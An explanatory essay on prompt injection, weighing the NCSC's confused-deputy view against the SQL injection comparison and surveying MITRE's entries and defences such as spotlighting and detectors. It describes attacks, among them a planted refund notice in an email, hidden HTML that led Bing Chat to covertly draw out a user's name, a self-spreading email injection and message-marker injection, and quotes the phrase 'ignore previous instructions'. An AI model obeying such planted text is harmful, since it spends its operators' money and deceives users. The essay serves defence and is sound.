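# Prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem: what cyber agencies advise and how far the SQL injection comparison holds

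## Prompt injection in systems that read untrusted text

Prompt injection is an attack on applications that use a language model. The attacker places text where the application will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the text makes the application act against the wishes of the people who run or use it. The attack can be written in ordinary sentences and requires no password or malicious program. Security specialists have compared it with two older problems, SQL injection and the "confused deputy", and each comparison leads developers towards different defences.

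### Models, prompts and tools

A language model is a program that continues the text it receives, called the prompt. It processes the text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one, and repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next and adds it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which researchers first demonstrated prompt injection, has about 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from web text, books and Wikipedia, according to *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025). A developer who wants a translation writes the request into the prompt in plain English, without reprogramming GPT-3.

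Applications build prompts by joining pieces of text. In the simplest case, the developer writes a fixed sentence asking for a translation into Spanish, the software appends the visitor's text, and the model receives both as one string. Later interfaces reserve a place for the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, and use labels to mark the user's messages. But the labels are also tokens, and the model still processes a single sequence. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

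Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, describes an accidental case from 2024. Someone had built a chatbot that searched the documentation for one of his programs and added the passages it found to the prompt. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a witty gerbil because the search had retrieved release notes containing an example instruction for a model to pretend to be one.

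A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes a set of tools in the prompt, giving each tool's name and the values it needs. The model can then produce a tool call, which is a request that names one tool and fills in the values. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools is called an agent.

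### A shop's mailbox assistant

Suppose a shop runs an agent on its customer mailbox. The agent has tools for reading customers' emails, looking up orders and issuing refunds. Its system prompt contains the shop's refund policy and an instruction to reply politely.

A customer emails to say that a lamp arrived broken. The software fetches the email and adds it to the prompt. The model produces a call to look up the order, and the software runs the call and adds the order record to the prompt. The model then produces a refund call with the order number, the amount and the account to pay. The payment software sends the refund, and the model drafts an apology.

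Now a second email arrives. It opens with a dull question about delivery times. Further down, perhaps in white letters on a white background, comes a passage that its author wrote for the assistant and not for the staff. It has the tone of a notice from the shop's management, and it presents a refund as already approved and overdue. The account it names belongs to a stranger, someone who has never bought anything from the shop. (Whether the stranger is the sender or an accomplice makes no difference to the software.)

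The application handles this email the same way as the first. If the model treats the planted passage as an instruction, it produces a well-formed refund call, and payment software that checks only the call's format will pay. The sender has no login to the refund system but doesn't need one, because the assistant already has permission to pay refunds and the email only has to get the assistant to use it.

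Telling the assistant to ignore every request in an email would defeat its purpose, because the customer with the broken lamp is also making a request. Both emails are untrusted text, meaning text whose author has no right to direct the application. A customer may ask for a refund, but whether they get one depends on the shop's policy. The assistant has to work out what each sender wants and then decide what to do without letting the sender make that decision, and it does both with the same model and the same sequence of tokens.

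### How the attack got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter. He prompted the model to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the joke phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, which it must not follow.

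A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He modelled it on SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. He thought both attacks involved joining strings. The same week, strangers publicly demonstrated the attack on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. They got it to recite its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Willison had hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, but four days after naming the attack he admitted, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), that he had no reliable way to stop it.

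Others had found the flaw before it had a name. The company Preamble published emails in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) to show that it had reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and that OpenAI had confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. The next day its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment under Bruce Schneier's post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). The evidence for the May date is Preamble's own, but the security firm NCC Group accepted it. NCC Group's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the flaw public.

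Even the word "injection" had appeared in a paper submitted on 5 September 2022, a week before Willison's post. In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) asked models to classify an item, then added a sentence, which they called the "injection", telling the models to ignore the request and give a wrong answer. In the GPT-3 case they show, the model rated the planted answer more likely than the true one by a margin of nearly 14%. So Preamble has a good claim to the discovery, and Willison to the name and the comparison with SQL injection.

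### Injection without access

In all these early cases the attacker typed or tweeted directly to the application, which is direct prompt injection. The email to the shop is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no direct access to the system and works through content that the system later reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and built the first set of demonstrations in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023).

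The researchers mainly tested mock applications and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The mock applications ran on OpenAI's models and had tools for web search, email, an address book and a simple memory, all of which returned content that the researchers had prepared. Bing Chat was a live product running on GPT-4 that could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. For Bing Chat, they hid instructions in a page's HTML comments, which a human visitor would not see. In one session, the hidden text told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, moved on to his plans for the next day, learned that he was a journalist, asked whether he wrote under his own name, and later urged him to follow a link. The instructions had not specified any of these conversational moves. Microsoft's filter at the time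 ended a chat when a user typed a known trick prompt, but the same kind of prompt worked when it was inside a page.

The email mock-up most resembles the shop. A single incoming message led the assistant to read the user's address book and forward the message to the people in it, whose assistants could then do the same. In another test, the model stored part of the attack in its memory, and after a reset the attack resumed when the user asked the model to recall the last conversation. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were less effective. The planted comments worked in small examples but lost much of their effect in larger programs. Greshake and colleagues report demonstrations but no success rates, so their paper shows that indirect injection was possible against a widely used product, but not how often it would have worked.

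Those were early 2023 models, and newer ones are much harder to steer. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret. Willison reports in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, the running log on his blog, that nobody had succeeded after some 6,000 attempts. The agent's prompt told it never to reveal credentials or run commands based on an email. A shop whose assistant issues refunds in response to emails cannot ban acting on them outright, so the result probably overstates how well its system would resist injection. Anthropic has also published a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code, its programming agent, with an automatic check on the agent's actions switched on. Willison wants more independent confirmation before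 he relies on that result, and he still advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Indirect attacks on products have continued. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy described hidden instructions in a Word document that Microsoft's Copilot could copy into new documents it helped to draft, which then spread the attack further, much like the self-spreading email of 2023. Microsoft had 144 days' notice but had no fix for the whole class of attacks.

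### Jailbreaking is a separate problem

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model past its own rules, for example by coaxing it into giving a recipe for napalm. In a March 2024 post, Willison wrote that an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text with untrusted text. The two attacks also have different victims. A jailbreaker is the user, and the usual damage is an embarrassing screenshot for the model's maker. In the shop's case, the user is the shop, and the attacker is an outsider who spends its money.

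The distinction matters to anyone buying a defence. A filter trained on jailbreaks looks for forbidden subjects, and may well catch a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story. But a request to refund an order contains nothing forbidden and is normal in a shop's mailbox. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and whose account it names.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap in places. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can help an injection get past a filter that is itself a language model. NIST, the US standards institute, counted jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection in its January 2024 taxonomy, which Willison called a misclassification in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*. Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security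 Teams Real Risks* points out that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, also put jailbreaking under prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for users who get round content restrictions. A percentage reported for "prompt injection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two attacks the testers ran.

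### The NCSC's post

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the country on cyber security. On 8 December 2025 it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for security professionals by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. The NCSC withholds the surnames of most of its staff, according to The Record's article *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The post is one official's argument, written partly in the first person, and he hedges its central prediction.

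David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because SQL injection has a complete remedy and prompt injection may never have one. He explains that a language model only predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, so a hidden sentence in a candidate's CV can act as an order to the recruitment software scoring it. He proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program with its own authority, which someone without that authority can trick it into using on their behalf. He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and says a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

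## Code injection, and how prompt injection compares with it

David C's argument against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection depends on how a database reads a command, which is easiest to follow in an example attack.

### An order search built by joining strings

SQL is the language in which most programs send commands to a database. Suppose the shop with the mailbox assistant also has a website where customers can search their past orders. Customer 17 logs in and types "lamp" into the search box. The website's software builds a query by putting the search word between two fixed pieces of text:

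```
"SELECT item, total FROM orders WHERE customer = 17 AND item = '" + search + "'"
```

The database receives one string:

```
SELECT item, total FROM orders WHERE customer = 17 AND item = 'lamp'
```

Before it looks at any orders, the database parses the string, which means that it works out the grammatical structure and stores it as a tree. Here the condition after WHERE is an AND with two comparisons below it, and the database returns an order only if both are true:

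```
AND
├─ customer = 17
└─ item = 'lamp'
```

Now customer 17 searches for `' OR 'a'='a` instead. The software joins the pieces exactly as before, and the condition becomes:

```
customer = 17 AND item = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

The first character of the input closes the quotation that the developer opened, and the developer's closing mark completes the last `'a'`. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the tree now has an OR at the top:

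```
OR
├─ AND
│  ├─ customer = 17
│  └─ item = ''
└─ 'a' = 'a'
```

The letter a always equals itself, so the condition is true for every row, and customer 17 sees all of the shop's orders. The database correctly ran a valid query, but the OR in that query came from the user's input rather than the developer's code.

The hacker magazine Phrack described attacks of this kind in 1998, and David C puts their peak at around 2010. Even a small mistake could do a lot of damage. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) mentions a major university whose login page for applicants had much the same flaw as the shop's search. An attacker could have retrieved personal information about any of several hundred thousand people, and the university had to notify all of them.

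Escaping the quotation marks in input does not always prevent SQL injection. Escaping doubles each mark so that the database reads it as an ordinary character. In an example from Su and Wassermann, an online store escapes both the customer's name and the type of credit card before it looks up the customer's saved cards. But the card type is a number, and SQL numbers are written without quotation marks. The input `2 OR 1=1` therefore contains nothing to escape, and it returns every card number in the database. Banning quotation marks would leave the same vulnerability and would also reject names such as O'Brian.

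### Injection as a change of structure

Su and Wassermann believed they were the first to define the attack formally. Under their definition, an input is an attack if it changes the query's parse tree around it instead of filling a single position in the tree.

They describe a web application as a function P that turns a visitor's inputs i₁, …, iₙ into a query q = P(i₁, …, iₙ). It does so by joining constant strings with the inputs, each of which may first pass through a filter f, such as one that escapes quotation marks. The developer chooses a set U of grammatical types that visitors may supply, for example numbers and pieces of text. An input has a valid form if some node of the tree has a type in U and the text below that node is exactly the input. The query q is then an injection attack if both of these conditions hold:

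- q has a valid parse tree, so the database would run it;
- at least one filtered input fₖ(iₖ) appears in q without having a valid form there.

The input "lamp" passes because it is the whole of one text value. The input `' OR 'a'='a` fails because it starts inside one text value and ends inside another, so no single node of the tree covers exactly that input.

Since the definition refers only to grammar, a program can check whether a query meets it. Su and Wassermann's SQLCHECK places a marker before and after each input and keeps the markers in place while the application joins its strings into a query. It then parses the query with a modified SQL grammar that allows marked text only where a permitted form belongs, and blocks any query that doesn't parse. Su and Wassermann prove that this procedure lets a query through exactly when it is valid SQL and not an attack under their definition.

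They also tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language SQLCHECK blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, adding about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from lists of real exploits whose makers had not been trying to defeat SQLCHECK, so the test alone would be weak evidence that it can stop a determined attacker. The proof is stronger evidence because it also covers inputs that nobody has thought of yet.

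The definition assumes that the developer's constant strings express what the developer wanted. So if the developer carelessly writes a query that deletes a table, the query is harmful but isn't an injection attack.

### Parameterised queries

Most developers do not need a checker, because databases offer a way to fix the tree in advance. In a parameterised query, the website sends the text of the command with placeholders where the values will go:

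```
SELECT item, total FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND item = ?
```

The database parses this text and builds the tree, an AND with two comparisons, each with one empty leaf. Only then does the website send the two values, and the database "binds" them, which means that it places each one in its leaf. It doesn't parse them. If customer 17 sends `' OR 'a'='a` now, the database searches for an item with that peculiar name and finds none. The developer needs no list of dangerous characters, and O'Brian can shop in peace. (Some client libraries only imitate the procedure, by escaping the values and sending one joined string. Their protection is as good as their escaping.)

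Parameterized queries protect only values. A placeholder cannot stand for a table or column name, so if customers can choose which column to sort by, the developer has to check their choice against a list of permitted names. Parameterized queries also don't help when a stored procedure builds SQL from strings and then runs it, because the procedure joins the strings after the values have been bound.

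It also fails for applications that store pieces of queries. Su and Wassermann mention Bugzilla, a bug-tracking program that lets people save search conditions. In such an application, a malicious user could save a condition that also deletes a table, give it a harmless label, and wait for a colleague to run it. This is called a stored, or second-order, attack. A grammar check can handle it by permitting only conditions, but a placeholder for a plain value cannot.

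Even a correctly bound value may be one the visitor has no right to use. If the shop looks up orders by number alone, customer 17 can type someone else's order number, and the parameterised query will fetch that order.

### The NCSC's argument against the comparison

David C groups SQL injection with cross-site scripting and buffer overflows. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets text into a web page that other people open, and their browsers run part of the text as a program. Su and Wassermann describe an auction site that displays item numbers typed in by sellers. One seller's "number" contains a script, and anyone who clicks on it sends the attacker their cookie, a small record that websites often use to keep a visitor logged in. A buffer overflow happens when a program copies input into a block of memory without checking that it fits. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which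 may hold the address of the code the processor will run next. An attacker can change that address so that the processor runs bytes the attacker supplied.

His case against adding prompt injection to this family has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In each of these flaws, a system executes as an instruction something that it should have handled as data.
2. The system that does the executing already treats instructions and data differently, and the fix enforces that difference.
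3. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far.
4. So there may never be a fix for prompt injection as strong as the fix for SQL injection.

Parameterised queries support the claim that fixes enforce an existing separation. A database already distinguishes an operator such as OR from a text value, and binding only ensures that the visitor's input is treated as a value. The post's hardware example fits less well. David C cites Arm's Memory Tagging Extension as marking memory by purpose, but it actually tags small blocks of memory and checks that the pointer used to reach a block carries the same tag. This catches many overflows but doesn't separate code from data. The no-execute setting of modern processors is a better example because it prevents the processor from running anything in memory marked as data.

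Older processors would run any bytes in memory, and engineers added the no-execute setting later. So a system's lack of an inherent distinction between instructions and data doesn't prove that nobody can add one, and the same might be true of language models. But a processor fetches a byte in order to run it, and the hardware can place a check at that step. A language model has no separate step for executing instructions. Every token in the prompt, whoever wrote it, can affect the computation of the next one. Researchers are trying to create a separation through training and new architectures, and David C allows for the possibility that they will succeed by writing only that a complete fix may "never" arrive.

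Su and Wassermann's definition brings out a further difference, which matters more for the shop. The email with the planted refund notice works as an attack even though it stays within its place in the prompt. A checker that compared the structure of the prompt before and after the email was inserted would find the same structure that an email about a broken lamp produces.

In the order search, a value that stays in its leaf can affect only which orders match, but an email that stays in its place can still affect whether the shop pays a refund, as it is meant to. Keeping untrusted text in its place is a complete defence only if the text can do no harm there, which isn't true for most agents.

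### An injection entry in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of mistakes that lead to security flaws. Its classification of prompt injection seems to conflict with the NCSC's position. *CWE-1427* is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and its parent is CWE-77, command injection, the general class that includes attacks on databases and operating systems. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and it appeared that November. MITRE had earlier added prompt injection as an example under CWE-77 itself. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026 according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), restructured much of the catalogue but changed only the examples in CWE-1427.

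The two bodies disagree less than the classification suggests. MITRE describes the weakness much as David C does: the model fails to distinguish the developer's directives from other people's input, and often has no way to do so. MITRE also notes in the entry that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, which is that the developer built the prompt from untrustworthy third-party sources. We can therefore infer little about the shop's email from the entry's place under command injection. MITRE also lists the entry among weaknesses specific to AI. For his own confused-deputy proposal, David C links to another entry in the catalogue, CWE-441, on unintended intermediaries.

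The disagreement is sharper on remedies. MITRE rates input sanitising as highly effective and describes it as keeping out "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters". This advice comes from SQL, where a quotation mark can be dangerous. The planted refund notice contains only ordinary characters, so sanitising of this kind would remove nothing from it.

MITRE's two worked examples show where such advice succeeds and where it fails. In one, a chatbot explains the difference between two catalogue entries. The visitor should supply two identifiers, but an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second. MITRE's fix accepts only inputs that consist of "CWE-" followed by digits. An added request can't match that pattern, so the fix is complete. It works because valid inputs have a fixed format, which a customer's email does not have.

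The other example is a joke-telling agent that has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when a visitor asks about it. MITRE's fix is to add instructions to refuse such questions, and the entry claims that the risk is then "significantly mitigated". That is optimistic, because Goodside's warning to GPT-3 failed, and newer models follow such warnings far better but not always. MITRE adds that the developer could take the secret out of the prompt, which is the better fix. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, now advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover whatever is in the system prompt and to keep credentials out of it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

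### Testing and patching

A developer can find most SQL injection flaws by checking the code for queries built by joining strings. A test for them gives the same result each time, because the same input always produces the same parse tree. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so MITRE recommends running each test several times. It also recommends repeating all the tests whenever the developer changes the model or its maker updates it.

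Even a long series of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it appears. About 6,000 emails failed to get the secret out of Irarrázaval's agent. If they had been independent attempts of equal quality, they would show with 95% confidence that such an attempt succeeds less than about 0.05% of the time. But attackers learn from their failures, and the next one may use a method that none of the 6,000 tried. Su and Wassermann's proof has no counterpart for prompts, because such a proof would need a formal definition of a hostile email, and none exists.

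Vendors patch individual prompt injection flaws. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerability records under CWE-1427. One, from November 2026, concerns a chat assistant in a product called OpsTree REMS. Logged-in users could get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. A record in the GCVE database for GitLab, a code management platform, lists an upgrade as the solution, as a record for an SQL flaw would. An upgrade can close one route, for instance by removing a tool or a source of untrusted text, but other wordings may still work on the model. An SQL query rewritten with placeholders, by contrast, stays repaired until somebody changes it.

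| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The database parses a visitor's value as part of the command | Untrusted text influences what the model does, even if it stays in its place |
| Stored variants | A saved piece of a query does its damage when a colleague runs it, as Su and Wassermann describe | An email, web page or stored memory does its damage when the application reads it |
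| Grammar | Every valid query has a parse tree | Ordinary prose has none that settles what the model will do; only message markers and fields with a fixed format do |
| Completeness of the fix | Complete for values; names and pieces of queries need other checks | None known for free text; David C advises reducing likelihood and impact |
| Testing | Developers can inspect the code, and results repeat exactly | MITRE advises repeating each test, and testing again after every change of model |
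| Patching | Rewriting the query removes the flaw | An upgrade closes a route; other wordings and routes may remain |
| Lists of forbidden phrases | They miss attacks, but developers can do without them | They miss attacks, and developers have no complete alternative |

Lists of forbidden phrases fail for similar reasons against SQL injection and prompt injection. Su and Wassermann object that a filter for known bad strings gives no information about the structure of the resulting query. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker has endless ways to say the same thing. Developers who remember how poorly such filters protected databases can apply that lesson to prompts, but they may be wrong to expect that a complete fix will then make the filters unnecessary, as one did for SQL injection.

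### Where the comparison holds in full

Part of a prompt does have a grammar, because the markers that label each message are special tokens that ordinary text should never produce. If the shop's software converts a typed copy of such a marker into the real token, a customer can end her own message early and begin a new one that carries the developer's label. This is injection in Su and Wassermann's sense, because her input changes the structure of the prompt outside her own message.

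It also has an exact fix. The model's maker defines the markers, so the list is short and complete, and the software can delete them from untrusted text or encode them as ordinary characters. MITRE's entry recommends keeping such markup out of the input. SQLCHECK had the same problem, because a patient attacker could have guessed its markers, which were random four-letter strings. Su and Wassermann proposed escaping any copies in the input. Even then, an attacker can still write in plain words that the message comes from the shop's management, as the sender of the refund email did.

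The other case concerns the model's output. Suppose the shop adds a chatbot that answers questions about stock by writing SQL and sending it to the database. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) considers a chatbot of this kind whose database account can read every table and run any kind of command. The attacker is an ordinary visitor to the website, who doesn't need to know SQL. A request in plain English to list every customer's address, or to delete the orders, may be enough, because the model translates it into a command and the software runs it.

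*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) examined such "prompt-to-SQL" attacks in applications built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software. The researchers found these applications highly susceptible. They proposed four defences that developers could add to LangChain and tested them on one realistic application. Current models may well refuse the cruder requests, but a refusal is never guaranteed, and the database behind the model can enforce much firmer limits.

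A parameterised query doesn't help if the model writes the whole command, because there is no developer's parse tree to protect. Saved searches in Bugzilla are similar, since the untrusted part includes structure as well as values. The developer can restore the separation by writing a fixed set of parameterised queries and letting the model only choose one and fill in the values. If that is too restrictive, a grammar check can limit the model to supplying a search condition. Su and Wassermann point out that an input confined to a comparison can at most change how many rows the query returns, and cannot modify the database. This would protect the shop's orders from being deleted but not from being read, so the chatbot's database account should also be unable to read tables that visitors have no reason to see.

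Similar measures apply to other systems that receive model output. If the chatbot's answer appears on a web page, the software should encode it so that the browser displays any script in it as text, as MITRE's catalogue chatbot does. If the output goes to a shell, the program that takes typed operating-system commands, the software should pass each value separately instead of joining them into one line. In one case that MITRE lists, a library that used a language model to generate SQL also charted the results, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make it run arbitrary Python code instead of the charting code.

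MITRE has a separate entry, CWE-1426, for applications that fail to validate a model's output, and OWASP ranks "improper output handling" tenth on its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. Validating output and handling it safely stops a successful prompt injection from also becoming an SQL injection, and the established fixes for SQL injection still work as well as before. These defences do not make the model harder to steer.

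### How rare SQL injection has become

David C writes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites", after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults in programming tools, but he gives no figures. Three days after his post, a notice from the US cyber security agency CISA, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), announced a ranking that is hard to reconcile with his claim. MITRE's list of the same name (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before. Related weaknesses are also on the list, with cross-site scripting first and three kinds of buffer overflow eleventh, fourteenth and sixteenth.

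The two claims are about different things. MITRE based its ranking on 39,080 records of reported software vulnerabilities, weighing how common and how severe each weakness was. A flaw in a little-used plug-in can produce a record just as one in a major product can, and the ranking doesn't show what share of websites has SQL injection flaws. According to MITRE's list, four of the SQL injection records appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with twenty for operating-system command injection, which ranks ninth. In OWASP's general list for web applications, injection of all kinds fell from third place in 2021 to fifth in 2025. David C may therefore be right about large, well-maintained websites, but "rarely" is too strong for software in general.

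The correction does not weaken his main argument, which requires only that a complete fix exists, but it makes his account of the history less reassuring. Parameterised queries work, and developers have had them for decades, yet new SQL injection flaws keep appearing because developers have to use them every time a query takes outside input.

Prompt injection has no comparable record so far. OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its list for language-model applications in August 2026, with prompt injection (LLM01) again at the top. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. The ranking reflects what practitioners fear, and the 29 records under CWE-1427 are few beside the tens of thousands in MITRE's data. Record-keeping may explain some of that gap, since a vulnerability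 record describes a flaw in a named product, and a company that connects a model to its own mailbox has no product to name. David C worries that developers will build language models into most applications before they have learned to design for the attack. SQL injection spread in roughly the same way, although developers had a fix for it that they could adopt.

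## Attempts to separate instructions from data in a language model

A parameterised query keeps a visitor's value inside its leaf of the parse tree, and the database doesn't look for commands there. Researchers have tried to give prompts both protections, some with SQL explicitly in mind. Keeping untrusted text within its assigned part of the prompt has proved easier than stopping the model from following instructions in that text. For the latter, researchers have relied mostly on training, which persistent attackers have repeatedly got past.

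### How a role label reaches the model

An application usually sends a current model a list of messages, each with a role. The developer's system prompt, the user's input and the output of tools have separate roles, and the text of an email belongs in the tool role. A software library joins the messages into one sequence and marks the roles with special tokens. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues note in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) that a well-written library prevents text from breaking out of its own message.

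The model then replaces every token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The table has one entry per token, so the word "refund" enters the model as the same numbers whether it comes from the shop's policy or from a stranger's email. An ordinary model has to learn in training to infer from context whether to follow a piece of text or only process it, as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues explain in *ASIDE* (2025).

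The effect of a role token depends on what the model has learned, and the token itself enforces nothing. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), some of this learning is deliberate, because model makers train their models to prioritize system and user messages over tool output, and some is a by-product of training on conversations in which the model almost always obeys the system prompt. This makes mislabeling text risky. If the shop's software pasted emails into the system prompt, the model would give them more weight than it gives tool output.

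*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not "a hard security boundary". A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims to prove that models of the usual design, which represent instructions and data in a shared space with no enforced separation, cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly. Even if the proof is right, it does not cover models with a different architecture or rule out a defence that fails only very rarely.

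### Measuring separation and measuring harm

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed the first quantitative measure of how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat a model g as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data, which returns a probability distribution over possible answers. They take a task s, a piece of data d and an unrelated extra instruction x, called the probe. The model runs once with the probe in the data and once with the probe in the instruction:

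```
sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]
```

D measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. A program that joined its two inputs into one string, as the GPT-3 applications of 2022 did, would behave identically in both runs and score zero, while a model that obeys the probe only when it appears in the instruction would score high.

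Nobody can compute D over every possible answer, so the researchers gave each probe a "witness", a word that appears if the model obeys the probe and rarely appears otherwise. In one case, the task is to judge the mood of a passage about a failed product launch. The passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has obeyed the probe. The practical score covers only the cases in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the share of those cases in which the witness is absent when the probe is in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of all cases in which the model obeys the probe when it is in the instruction.

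Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% for separation on 9,160 such cases, with the system prompt as the instruction and the user's message as the data. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, so greater ability didn't bring better separation. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had helped write the test. Further training raised the seven open models' average separation score from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

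These results are for models from 2024, and the user's message is a poor stand-in for data because chat models are supposed to obey users. The definition also covers only whether a model carries out instructions it finds in the data. The fake email from the shop's management could instead state that a refund is approved and overdue, and a model with a perfect score might treat that as true and pay it.

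AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates an agent's working environment, with email and calendars, a bank, a travel agency and the chat program Slack. Each test combines an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attack text is placed where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program then checks whether the email went out or the money moved, so no human or model has to judge the result. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. It also describes the attacks it used as relatively simple, and many later defences got their good scores against those attacks.

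### Marking outside text

The cheapest defence changes the text before the model reads it. Microsoft researchers call this spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions, each with a system prompt that explains the marking and forbids the model to obey the marked text:

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text.
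- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that a customer's complaint reads "my^lamp^arrived^broken".
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that capable models can read.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, more than half of the attacks worked. Delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at its tasks, though GPT-4 still performed adequately. The researchers advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbol can include it in the injected text.

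Spotlighting marks text to tell the model where it came from. Google's experience with Gemini suggests that the marks may help for a different reason. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. It appears to have worked mainly by breaking the attacker's trigger phrases into unfamiliar tokens. If so, the model was failing to read the attack properly rather than recognising the text as untrusted and declining to follow its instructions.

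*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes another scheme, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which varies the prompt's separators and layout so that an attacker can't predict them. SQLCHECK's random markers served the same purpose, but they worked because a parser enforced the boundaries they marked, and no parser does this for a prompt.

### Detectors and filters

A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model trained to sort text into two classes, that checks the main model's input or output and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Much of its appeal is that a developer can add one without changing the main model. Detectors are trained on known attacks and harmless prompts, and they tend to flag harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. A detector called PIGuard was trained to avoid this. It was published with NotInject, a set of harmless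 prompts full of such words, which measures the problem.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* objects that such tests ignore what a particular agent is meant to do. This is the main difficulty for the shop, since a general-purpose detector has no information about which accounts the shop may pay.

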